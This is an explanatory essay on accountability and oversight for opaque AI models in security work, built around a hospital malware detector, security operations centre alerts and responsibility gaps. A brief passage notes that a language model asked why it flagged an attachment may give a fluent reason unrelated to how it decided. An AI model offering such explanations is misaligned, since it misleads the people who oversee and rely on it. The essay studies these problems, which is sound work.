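# Accountability and oversight when security systems rely on opaque AI models

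## What does it mean for an AI system to be opaque to its users?

An AI system is opaque to a person when that person cannot see its inputs, how it turns them into a result, or the result itself. The engineers who built a system may therefore understand it well, while it is opaque to a guard who sees only a red box around somebody's jacket. Security teams, police forces, schools, border agencies and intelligence services act on the results of such systems when they quarantine a file, stop somebody at a gate or identify a face in a video. If nobody involved can explain how the system produced a result, it is hard to hold the organisation accountable for what it did next, that is, to make it explain and justify its actions to a body that can impose consequences.

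Security work uses AI mainly in four areas. In cyber defence, models classify files, logins and network traffic as harmless or suspect. In weapons screening, they detect guns and knives in camera or scanner images. Face recognition compares a face in an image with a database of known faces and reports likely matches. In intelligence analysis, the uses Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) list in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* include translating and summarising texts, filtering and flagging material for a human analyst, and searching behaviour for patterns, though agencies keep most of this secret. They also cite a University of Missouri model that searched satellite images of 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for missile sites and matched human analysts' 90% accuracy at eighty times their speed.

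### A file with a score of 0.87

Suppose a hospital buys a malware detector from an outside supplier. A contractor emails the finance office a small program for printing invoices. Before anyone can open it, the detector passes the file to its model, a mathematical function whose settings come from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The file is the model's input. Its output is a score of 0.87, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). The hospital has set a threshold of 0.80, and any file that scores above the threshold goes into quarantine. So the program vanishes from the inbox and an analyst on the security team gets an alert. (A score of 0.87 is a position on a scale. It need not mean an 87% chance that the file is malicious.)

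If the contractor's program was harmless, the alert is a false positive. If a malicious file scores 0.60 the next day and reaches the inbox without an alert, that is a false negative. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which presents a public dataset for malware models, reports this trade-off for a model tested on 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files. With the threshold at 0.871, the model flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless files and caught about 93% of the malicious ones, giving at most 100 false alarms and roughly 7,000 misses. A file scoring 0.87 would have just avoided an alert. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on up to 1% of harmless files, the model caught more than 98% of the malicious ones, which reduced the misses to fewer than 2,000 but allowed up to 1,000 false alarms.

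These percentages are shares of files, but an analyst reviewing alerts needs to know what share of the alerts are real. Suppose the hospital scans a million files a month and 100 of them are malicious. At the stricter setting, the model catches 93 of those but also flags up to 1,000 harmless files, so as few as one alert in twelve may be real.

The test also used a dataset that Anderson and Roth themselves call relatively easy, because more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged each malicious file in it. For *EMBER2024*, the dataset's successor, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) searched for hard cases and found 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first. On a rescan at least a month later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file as malicious. In the meantime, every product missed all of these files,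 so analysts had no alert to investigate.

### Three reasons why nobody can say where the score came from

A contractor who asks why his program scored 0.87 may get no answer. Most accounts of this opacity go back to a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which Besold and Uckelman (2018) summarise in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. Burrell traced opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, to the observer's lack of technical skill, and to the scale and complexity of models that learn from data.

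Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity to understand. The supplier does not publish what its model measures, because competitors could copy it and malware writers could adjust their files until the score dropped below the threshold. Security researchers have long debated this defence, known as "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. They concede that hiding a system's design slows attackers down, but they object to relying on it because it also shuts out people who would have found the flaws and reported them.

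A system can also be opaque because its users lack the skill to understand it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, compares such a user to a motorist who opens the bonnet and doesn't understand what he sees. The hospital's finance manager could receive the detector's entire source code and understand the detector no better.

Scale can also make a model opaque. EMBER is a useful example because Anderson and Roth released the features, the code and the trained model for anyone to examine. Their software first turns each file into a list of 2,351 numbers, including its size, counts of each byte value and measures of how random each part looks. Some of the raw material is readable, such as the names of the Windows functions that a program calls. But the software assigns those names to 1,024 slots using a formula that can put unrelated names in the same slot, so a high number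 in slot 611, for example, doesn't identify any one function. The model then runs the list through 100 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers with up to 31 possible end points, and combines the end points reached into one score.

That model is small, with fewer than 10,000 adjustable settings. An engineer could follow the contractor's file through every tree and reproduce the 0.87 exactly, but still have no reason for it that fits in a sentence. Joyce and colleagues' later version uses 2,568 numbers as input and 500 rounds of tree-building, with 64 end points per tree.

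Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, further distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could understand it given enough skill and time, and opaque in principle when no human can, including its developers. They hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. Calling something like EMBER opaque in principle seems too strong, since a person can follow every step, but there is no summary that a human mind can hold. Their point about time is harder to dispute. If a supplier retrains its model every few weeks, a careful review may be out of date before the reviewer finishes it.

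Burrell points out that each source of opacity needs a different remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to AI governance. Disclosure ends secrecy, and hiring an expert makes up for a lack of skill, but neither produces an understandable reason from the output of 100 decision trees. The contractor faces all three sources at once. If the supplier disclosed its model, he would need an expert to read it, and the expert still couldn't turn the trees' combined output into a reason.

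### What exactly is out of sight

Burrell also wrote that, for the person who receives a result, the inputs "may be entirely unknown or known only partially". The hospital's analyst knows that the detector scored a file, but she may not know whether the score also depended on the sender's address or on how often the same file had turned up at the supplier's other customers.

So it helps to keep four things apart:

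- The inputs and the training data. The inputs are whatever the model received in this case; the training data are the examples from which it got its settings.
- The workings, which raise two separate questions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity" (why did this file score 0.87?) from "learning opacity" (how did training on those examples produce a model that scores files this way?). The philosopher Anders Søgaard draws nearly the same line, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports.
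- The outputs. A product can show the analyst a score, or only the word "malicious", or nothing at all beyond an empty inbox.
- The fact of use. Somebody who does not know that a model was involved has no reason to ask about the other three.

In the hospital case, under fairly ordinary commercial arrangements, the overseer might be an outside body with the power to examine the matter, such as a regulator or a court.

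| Who | Inputs and training data | Workings | Output | Fact of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, yes; the contractor's file only if the product sends it back | Code and settings, but no short reason for the score | Only if the product reports back | Knows that the hospital bought a licence |
| Analyst | The file, but no training data | No | The alert and the score | Yes |
| Manager | Neither | No | Monthly totals | Yes |
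| Affected person (the contractor) | His own file only | No | At most a notice that the hospital blocked his email | Perhaps not |
| Overseer | Nothing until it asks | No, unless the supplier cooperates | Whatever the hospital kept | Only if somebody brings it up |

The supplier understands the model's workings best but doesn't know that a contractor lost a customer over this. Only the contractor knows for certain that his program prints invoices, and he may never learn that a model scored it. Everything in the overseer's row depends on someone else deciding to tell it something or to keep a record.

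Some of the blanks are also harder to fill than others. The contractor could learn from a short email that the hospital uses a detector, but no email could fill the blank in the supplier's own "workings" cell.

### Unpredictable, inaccurate and secret systems

People use "opaque" loosely for several other faults, and each of them can turn up without it.

Opacity is different from unpredictability. A checkpoint that searches one passenger in twenty at random is unpredictable by design but not opaque, because anyone can read the rule. EMBER's model is opaque but predictable in that it gives the same file the same score every time, though hardly anyone can say why. Opacity and unpredictability often occur together, because users who cannot see how a system works cannot tell in advance where it will go wrong. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose detector flags an unarmed person as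 a threat, an error that no user could have foreseen. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The detector's opacity makes the mistake a surprise, but the mistake does no harm because the guard can see on the screen whether the person is carrying a gun. The hospital's analyst cannot check a file just by looking at it.

A model can be inaccurate without being opaque. The Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool from around 2012, was a single decision tree built on seven measurements, such as the number of sections in a file. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their test files, it flagged 53% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the malicious ones. Anyone could read the tree, but the most likely cause of its errors was in the training data, which was never released. Other researchers suspected that the harmless training examples came largely from Windows itself, so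 the tree had learned to separate Windows files from everything else. Nobody could check this without the data, and Anderson and Roth left open whether bias or age was to blame.

Secrecy is harder to distinguish from opacity because it is one of opacity's causes. PE-Miner, a malware detector from 2009, used 189 measurements, and its best version was a decision tree that its builders could follow branch by branch. It was opaque to outsiders only because its builders chose to withhold many of the measurements, some of them under a non-disclosure agreement, and they could have quickly ended that opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with the same distinction between models that are opaque to everyone because they are complex and models that are opaque only to people without access because they are proprietary.

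### What a general-purpose model adds

The hospital's detector does one job. Many newer systems start from a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and the difference matters for who can see what. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that governments use into five types:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Several American states decide benefit claims this way, and the failures there typically came from rules that somebody had coded wrongly.
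- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still read them. A county in Pennsylvania scores families for the risk of child abuse with a model of this type.
- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect. Face recognition belongs here. So do random forests, close relatives of EMBER's trees.
- General-purpose systems start with broad training, for instance on predicting the next word of a text, and somebody then adapts them to a particular task.
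- Agentic systems are general-purpose models that can use tools and pursue a goal over many steps.

Even much-cited papers can blur these distinctions. In the sample that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed, 31% opened with one type of system and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. A finding about a hand-coded benefits calculator may have little bearing on face recognition.

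General-purpose models are also black boxes, but Rystrøm and colleagues class them separately because of what they call externalisation. An organisation that trains its own single-purpose model cannot interpret how it works, but it has the training data, chose the task and ran the tests. With a general-purpose model, an outside provider usually does the training, knows what went into it and publishes the test results. Suppose the hospital replaces its detector with a language model that reads each email and its attachment. The model was never trained specifically to tell invoice software from malware. The provider's published benchmarks cover general abilities, and the hospital may be tempted to accept them instead of testing the model on its own mail. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot as a warning. The city built it on outside models without testing it enough on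 local law, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

When a user asks a language model why it called an attachment suspicious, it will give a fluent reason that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. This creates a further risk of false reassurance. EMBER's decision trees don't pose this risk because they produce no such explanations.

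This contrast fits security badly in one respect. Organisations often buy their cyber defence models, as the hospital bought its detector, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues write that organisations typically develop black-box models in-house. Joyce and colleagues describe large security companies that gather malware from their customers' machines and trade it among themselves, out of reach of most outside researchers. So even a single-purpose model involves a good deal of externalisation for its buyer. A general-purpose model adds a gap between the task it was built for and the task it now does. The hospital can ask a malware vendor what share of harmless files its product flags, and somebody can measure that share. Joyce and colleagues' model, for example, caught 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. There is no such figure for a language model that reads hospital email until someone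 builds a test for that task.

Some providers publish their models' weights (the learned settings), so the hospital could run such a model on its own machines and keep patients' correspondence in the building. This helps with privacy but does not reveal the training data or explain a score.

With an agentic system, users need to see a series of actions rather than the basis for a single score like 0.87. An agent might read the contractor's email, open the program in a test environment, block the sender and write to his employer while the analyst is at lunch. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking results afterwards is no longer enough, and that somebody has to be able to watch the system and stop it while it runs.

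## What does accountability need that opacity takes away?

Oversight means watching a system while it runs and stopping it if necessary. Accountability mostly starts later, when somebody asks the hospital to answer for what it has done. The word "accountability" is hard to define because people apply it to almost anything they admire in an organisation. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007).

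He himself defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor (a person or an organisation) has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

Suppose the hospital's security manager reacts to the 0.87 alert by leaving the contractor's program in quarantine and also striking him off the list of approved firms. He complains to the hospital's board. The manager is now the actor, the board is the forum, and the case goes through three stages:

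- Information. The manager tells the board what she did and why.
- Questioning. The board probes her account. Did anyone run the program in a test environment first? Did anyone ring the contractor?
- Judgement and consequences. The board may back her, reprimand her or make her put the contractor back on the list.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, though the forum need not impose any. Without that possibility, the manager would only be passing on information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad press, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can still report it to a parliament, which can put pressure on the minister.

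Responsibility is a looser idea than accountability. The manager is responsible for striking off the contractor even if nobody asks her about it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat responsibility as one part of accountability. The other parts are answerability (somebody is able and willing to give reasons, and somebody else is entitled to demand them) and exposure to sanctions, which can be as mild as moral blame.

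Liability, a legal duty to bear a cost, is separate from accountability. An insurer could pay for the contractor's lost business without anyone explaining the alert, and the board could question the manager without anyone owing the contractor money. Transparency alone does not provide accountability either. The hospital could publish its detector's error rates, but as Bovens points out, openness gives a forum information without obliging any particular forum to examine it.

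Oversight overlaps with accountability but also includes intervening before or during an event. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders, budgets and regulations that direct conduct in advance. Accountability concerns past conduct, although a manager who expects questions will probably take more care beforehand.

### The argument from opacity

With this definition, the worry about opaque models becomes a short argument:

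1. A forum can judge conduct only if it learns what the actor did and why.
2. When the actor relied on an opaque model, nobody in the organisation can say why.
3. So the forum cannot judge the conduct.

The first premise follows fairly directly from Bovens's first stage. A board could punish managers on results alone, but then it would treat a careful, unlucky manager the same as a careless one.

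The second premise is shakier, because "why" can refer to the score or to the manager's decision. Nobody can say in a sentence why the file scored 0.87. But the manager can say why she struck off the contractor. She saw an alert, the policy required her to act on alerts, and she had forty others to deal with that day. The board is judging her conduct, not the score, so the argument works only to the extent that the score was her sole reason.

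It also matters which part of the system is out of sight:

| What is hidden | Information | Questioning | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and training data | The manager cannot say what counted against the contractor | The contractor cannot correct a false record that he has never seen | The board cannot tell whether the hospital's data or the supplier's training caused the error |
| Workings | Nobody has a short reason for the score | The board can challenge the score but not the reasoning behind it | The board cannot tell a one-off error from one that will recur |
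| Outputs | Nobody can say whether the score was 0.81 or 0.99 | The board cannot ask whether such a score justified such a harsh response | The board cannot tell an analyst who ignored a warning from one who never got it |
| Fact of use | The contractor and the board hear only that "security" objected | Nobody thinks to ask about a model | Nobody faces any, except by accident |

Hiding the fact that an AI model is used damages accountability the most, because the process of holding someone to account never begins. Debates about AI focus mostly on how hard it is to see a model's workings, but when only the workings are hidden, the manager can still be questioned about much of their conduct.

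### Human judgement is opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* presents their reasoning as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.

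People often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards, which supports the first premise. The security manager may tell the board, and even believe, that she acted on the alert when she really acted out of dislike for the contractor, which began with a quarrel over an invoice. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want explanations of algorithmic decisions to refer to beliefs and aims, as the explanations people give each other do, instead of describing a system's "architectural innards".

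Hill accepts that humans are opaque but disputes the second premise. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while AI opacity varies with the data, the design and the goal, and changes fast. His examples include an AI that turns the universe into paper clips and the more ordinary worry that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas humans are "racist in predictable ways". A hospital board has met managers with grudges before and knows roughly what to ask them, but it has no comparable experience with a malware model.

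Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were a single kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. So his reply applies less strongly to a detector that a hospital has run unchanged for ten years than to one that the supplier retrains every few weeks. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but they tie it to two kinds of situation.

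Bovens's third stage offers a better reply, at least for accountability. He notes that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust what they do. The manager may not fully understand her own motives, but the prospect of a reprimand still gives her a reason to call the contractor first. The board can replace the model or change its threshold, but it cannot make the model careful by threatening it, because a decision tree has no interests that a sanction could harm.

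Zerilli and colleagues seem right that the "innards" are often the wrong thing to ask for. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and the chance to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. That standard would help the contractor, because there is no good reason to treat a program that prints invoices as malware, and an honest search for one would have exposed the mistake. But the detector's score doesn't come with that kind of reason, so somebody would still have to run the program and see what it does.

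### Judging a system by its purpose and results

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the second premise. He calls the idea of a pure black box a category error because it directs attention to the machinery and away from the people who decided that the machinery was fit for a purpose. Those people had reasons for their decision, good or bad, and a forum can examine those reasons.

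Accountability can begin with questions about the design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements. Builders of safety-critical systems already answer such questions in an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert.

The forum can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and what happens next. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. A reader can understand this finding about results without seeing the code.

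The hospital's board could similarly ask who chose the threshold of 0.80, request the supplier's test results and have someone count how many of last year's quarantined files were harmless. *Transparency As Design Publicity* goes further and proposes that designers disclose the system's goal, a measure of how far the system achieves it and the evidence behind that measure. Under this proposal, if the goal and the performance are good enough and the organisation uses the model consistently, every resulting decision counts as justified, including those based on a wrong prediction.

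The contractor may find this hard to accept, and he would be partly right. It seems reasonable for the quarantine, since the detector stops most malware and rarely flags a harmless file, though his happened to be one of the few. But most of the hospital's alerts may be false, so it had good reason to check before doing something as serious as striking him off the list.

The board also can't learn from an error rate what kind of error this was. The contractor's program may have been one of the unavoidable false alarms, or the model may flag nearly everything from small firms whose software few other customers use. Somebody would have to count false alarms by type of sender to detect the second problem. Missed attacks are even harder to count because, like the files Joyce and colleagues found, they may be detected only on a later scan.

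Kroll writes that information about a system's design almost always exists, but he concedes that it generally doesn't reach the people who need it for a review, and that good audit data achieve nothing if the authorities fail to act on them. He attributes both failures to the power of those who control the system, not to the technology. The cause affects the remedy, because pressure on the supplier can produce documents that already exist.

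### The choice to deploy is conduct

Long before the contractor sent his email, somebody at the hospital chose the detector, and somebody allowed a score to trigger action against an outside firm. Loi and Spielkamp hold that handing a task to a machine is still an action by the person who hands it over. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice" by whoever controls the system. On this view, the board doesn't need to know how the model produced the 0.87. It can ask why the hospital let a number that nobody could explain end a man's contract. The hospital can't defend itself by saying it couldn't see inside the model, because relying on such a model is part of the complaint.

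This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the board can find that the manager acted badly by relying on a bare score even if nobody ever explains it.

Judging the purchase leaves some things unsettled, though. The person who chose the detector may have left years ago. The supplier may have updated the model since, without anyone at the hospital approving the version that scored this file. How much the hospital could have learned before buying depends on what suppliers will tell their customers. And a judgement about the purchase doesn't tell the contractor what was wrong with his program, which he wants to know partly so that the next one gets through.

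A forum can judge the decision to rely on an opaque model and, with tests and records, how well the model works overall. But it often cannot judge whether there was good reason for the model's output, right or wrong, in a particular case, which is usually the one someone has complained about.

### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

A board that cannot work out what happened in a particular case will also struggle to decide whom to blame. Andreas Matthias described this difficulty for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. He argued that neither can in principle predict what a learning machine will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible. Society must either do without such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

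The hospital's detector fits this description only in part. Nobody could have predicted that this program would score 0.87, but anyone who had tested the detector could have predicted that some harmless programs would score that high. The false alarm may be nobody's fault, but somebody is probably responsible for the lack of any procedure for appealing against it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap out of four:

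- Culpability, which is the gap Matthias had in mind. Blame requires intention, knowledge or control, and an unpredictable system gives people a legitimate excuse.
- Moral accountability. People lose the ability to explain their own actions to each other, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- Public accountability. Discretion moves from public officials to IT experts and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise.
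- Active responsibility. The people who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as part of their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

The contractor's complaint concerns moral accountability and, if the hospital is public, public accountability. A manager could close the culpability gap by accepting all the blame and still be unable to tell the contractor anything about his file. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a bureaucracy can create such gaps even without machine learning. They are also sceptical of purely technical fixes, because making a model more explainable does not by itself change incentives or who gets to ask questions.

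The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a result that an outsider cannot work out who did what. Bovens traces it to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. It can arise even when nobody has an excuse. Bovens describes an organisation's conduct as often "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because the people who made a rule have often moved on before it fails. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) credits Helen Nissenbaum with applying the problem to computing in 1996. She reasoned that software comes from teams and often includes components that others wrote. At the hospital, one person bought the detector, another set the threshold, a third wrote the policy on approved firms and an analyst passed on the alert.

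Bovens lists four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the organisation itself to account, as when a regulator fines the hospital. It can start at the top, with a chief executive who answers to outsiders and then questions her own staff. It can pick any member of the organisation to answer for all of it, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. He considers this last approach the fairest, but it needs the most information, so opacity hinders it most. A regulator can fine the hospital without knowing who saw which score, but it can apportion blame between the analyst and the manager only if somebody recorded what each of them saw.

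Sometimes the forum blames the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human closest to an automated system takes the blame despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human absorbs the blame, which leaves the system's reputation intact.

Loi and Spielkamp describe a case that fits, though they don't use the term. A public servant in a personnel department ranks job applicants with rating software. She has had little training, her managers urge her to use the software for every case, and she has no time to do otherwise. She doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for the post. If an applicant complains, she can give her reasons truthfully, but they will be poor. Loi and Spielkamp hold that blaming or punishing her would not achieve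 accountability, because the people who set her deadlines and skimped on her training would not have to answer for anything. The hospital's analyst could easily end up in the same position, especially since people tend to believe a machine's answers, a tendency Kroll refers to as automation bias.

These differences affect what a forum should do. In a responsibility gap, everyone has a fair excuse, so punishing somebody would be unjust and the forum should instead change the rules for using the system. In a case of many hands, it needs to investigate who did what. In a moral crumple zone, it has to reconsider a verdict it has already reached, which it is unlikely to do unprompted. If the board dismisses the analyst, the threshold stays at 0.80 and the next contractor is treated the same way.

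### When no single organisation has the whole system

In the hospital example, everyone involved except the supplier worked for the hospital. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this picture is out of date, because organisations now often assemble software from services that other companies run, and each company keeps control of its own part. They mention exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition service for sale to universities.

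Suppose such software fails to match a student's face to her identity card and reports her as an impostor. The university runs the disciplinary hearing, the software company decided what happens after a failed match, and Amazon trained the model. This goes beyond the ordinary problem of many hands, because the people involved work for separate organisations and no common superior can summon them all.

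Each of these organisations also has what Cobbe and colleagues call an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. It knows the companies it deals with directly and perhaps the companies they deal with. A company that sells face recognition as a service may not know that somebody is using it to judge exam candidates. The university typically has no access to the model and often has little information about its training or testing. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was developed and how people use it, and in many cases nobody knows both.

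The chain may also change from one use to the next. In another of their examples, one service detects a face in a video, which triggers a second service to identify the person. A third then records the sighting and raises an alert. If the first service detects no face, the others never run. People may be able to tell which companies took part only after the result exists.

This complicates Kroll's proposal to judge systems by their results. Errors pass down the chain, so if a face recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every product built on it has the same weakness. Cobbe and colleagues add that statistical guarantees for separate components may fail when the components are combined. Every company in the student's case could therefore produce a good test report for its own part, and the combined system could still be unfit for deciding who cheated.

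The second and third of Bovens's stages suffer as well. A university panel can question the company that sold it the software, but probably not Amazon. Large providers offer smaller customers non-negotiable standard contracts, disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. They can do this because each customer depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on that customer. In the 1990s, Nissenbaum noticed that software vendors similarly insisted on their property rights while denying accountability for what the software did.

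One answer is to hold the university accountable for everything, since it chose to use the software. This is simple and gives the student somebody to complain to. But in criticising the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, Cobbe and colleagues warned that an organisation made answerable for a model it cannot inspect may just pretend to have checked it, while the company that controls the model escapes any obligation. A defender of the simple answer could reply that the university should refuse to buy what it cannot check, and that suppliers would disclose more if enough buyers refused. That depends on buyers having other suppliers to choose from, and Cobbe and colleagues describe a market that is consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

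They argue from the structure of the industry and from examples, and they don't measure how often the horizon causes an inquiry to fail. In a short chain with a cooperative supplier, it may not be much of an obstacle. They suggest ways to extend it, such as tracking data as it passes between companies or requiring providers to find out who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must. But a company that doesn't know whom it may have to answer to may also not know which records to keep, so the score that flagged the student as an impostor may no longer exist when she appeals.

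## What happens when a security team cannot see why a model raised an alert?

A security analyst has to decide what to do about an alert even if she cannot see why the model raised it. In larger organisations she works in a security operations centre, a team that watches computers and networks for signs of attack, usually day and night. Some organisations run their own centre and others pay an outside firm. Suppose the hospital uses an outside firm.

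### From sensor to response

At two in the morning, one of the hospital's servers sends 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address. This may be the nightly backup, or somebody may be stealing patient records. The centre handles the transfer in six stages, and something can drop out of sight at each of them:

1. Sensors. Programs on the hospital's computers and network equipment record the transfer as an event. If a machine has no sensor, the model gets no input from it.
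2. Detection. Written rules and trained models check every event. The model gives this one a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.80. Events that score lower go no further, and normally nobody looks at their scores.
3. Alert queue. A central system combines alerts with other records and ranks them. By now the 0.91 may have turned into the word "high".
4. First analyst. She checks whether the alert is real, then closes it or passes it on. She can consult only the records that the hospital shares with her firm.
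5. Escalation. A senior colleague or the hospital's own staff take over, and may know only what the first analyst wrote down.
6. Response. Somebody cuts the connection, isolates the server or does nothing. The first analyst may never hear which.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found a similar way of checking alerts in the seven centres where they interviewed staff. A lead analyst at an outside provider said the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications. Another interviewee had customers whose network diagrams were classified, so an analyst might have to judge an alert without seeing a map of the network.

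An alert can also go unanswered after one team passes it to another. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card data. A $1.6 million detection tool that Target had installed months earlier detected the malware. A team in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

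### Why most alerts are false

Alahmadi and colleagues write that most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. False alarms are so common because attacks are rare among ordinary events, a point the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made about intrusion detection in 2000. Most of the hospital's malware alerts may be false for the same reason.

Suppose the sensors record 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The model flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real.

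In general, if *b* is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the share of malicious events that the model flags and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001. Unless *f* is about as small as that, false alerts will outnumber true ones, however good the model is at catching attacks:

| Malicious events flagged | Harmless events flagged | True alerts | Missed attacks | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
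|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

At five minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts would take more than 100 eight-hour shifts. An analyst who closed them all unread would be right 99% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of her work. Judging analysts by how many alerts they close, as some centres do, is hardly better.

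Real centres group related alerts and filter out known harmless ones, so their analysts have a shorter queue than this, but the volumes are still large. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from a single centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. The share of alerts that are real also varies a lot. Among the 20 practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, one estimated that one alert in 100 was an actual threat, and another counted 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

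### Missed attacks leave nothing to review

Someone whose time is wasted by a false alert can complain, but the centre may not notice a missed attack until the hospital's files are offered for sale.

There is some sign of this difference in the survey. Fourteen of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine chose "neutral". A plausible explanation for the neutral answers is that these practitioners had no way to count missed attacks.

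Being unable to see why a model raised an alert affects how security teams adjust their detectors. A manager told Alahmadi and colleagues about reviewing past alerts with customers to find those that were only noise, but teams cannot review attacks that raised no alert in the same way.

Suppose an engineer at the centre responds to complaints by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, which moves the model from the table's top row to its third. The number of alerts falls by almost 90%, and the share of real ones rises from 1% to 8%. The model also now misses ten attacks a day instead of one, but the centre cannot easily measure missed attacks, so detection appears to have improved.

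The model's opacity makes this worse. If the engineer had switched off a written rule about large transfers at night, he could have told the hospital exactly what the centre had stopped looking for. Raising the threshold instead discards every event that scores between 0.80 and 0.90, and nobody can describe what those events have in common. He could run known attacks through the model to see which no longer raise an alert, but this wouldn't cover new kinds of attack. An unannounced update from the supplier can also shift the scores while the threshold stays the same.

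### An unusual event is not yet a reason to act

The model's score for the 40-gigabyte transfer means roughly "this differs from normal traffic", but the analyst needs to know whether somebody is stealing data and whether she should cut the connection. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this difference a "semantic gap" in a 2010 paper that asked why so few networks used machine learning to detect intrusions. To decide, the analyst needs facts that aren't in the traffic, such as when the hospital backs up its files and where it sends them.

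In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a manager reports that a language model kept mistakenly flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft.

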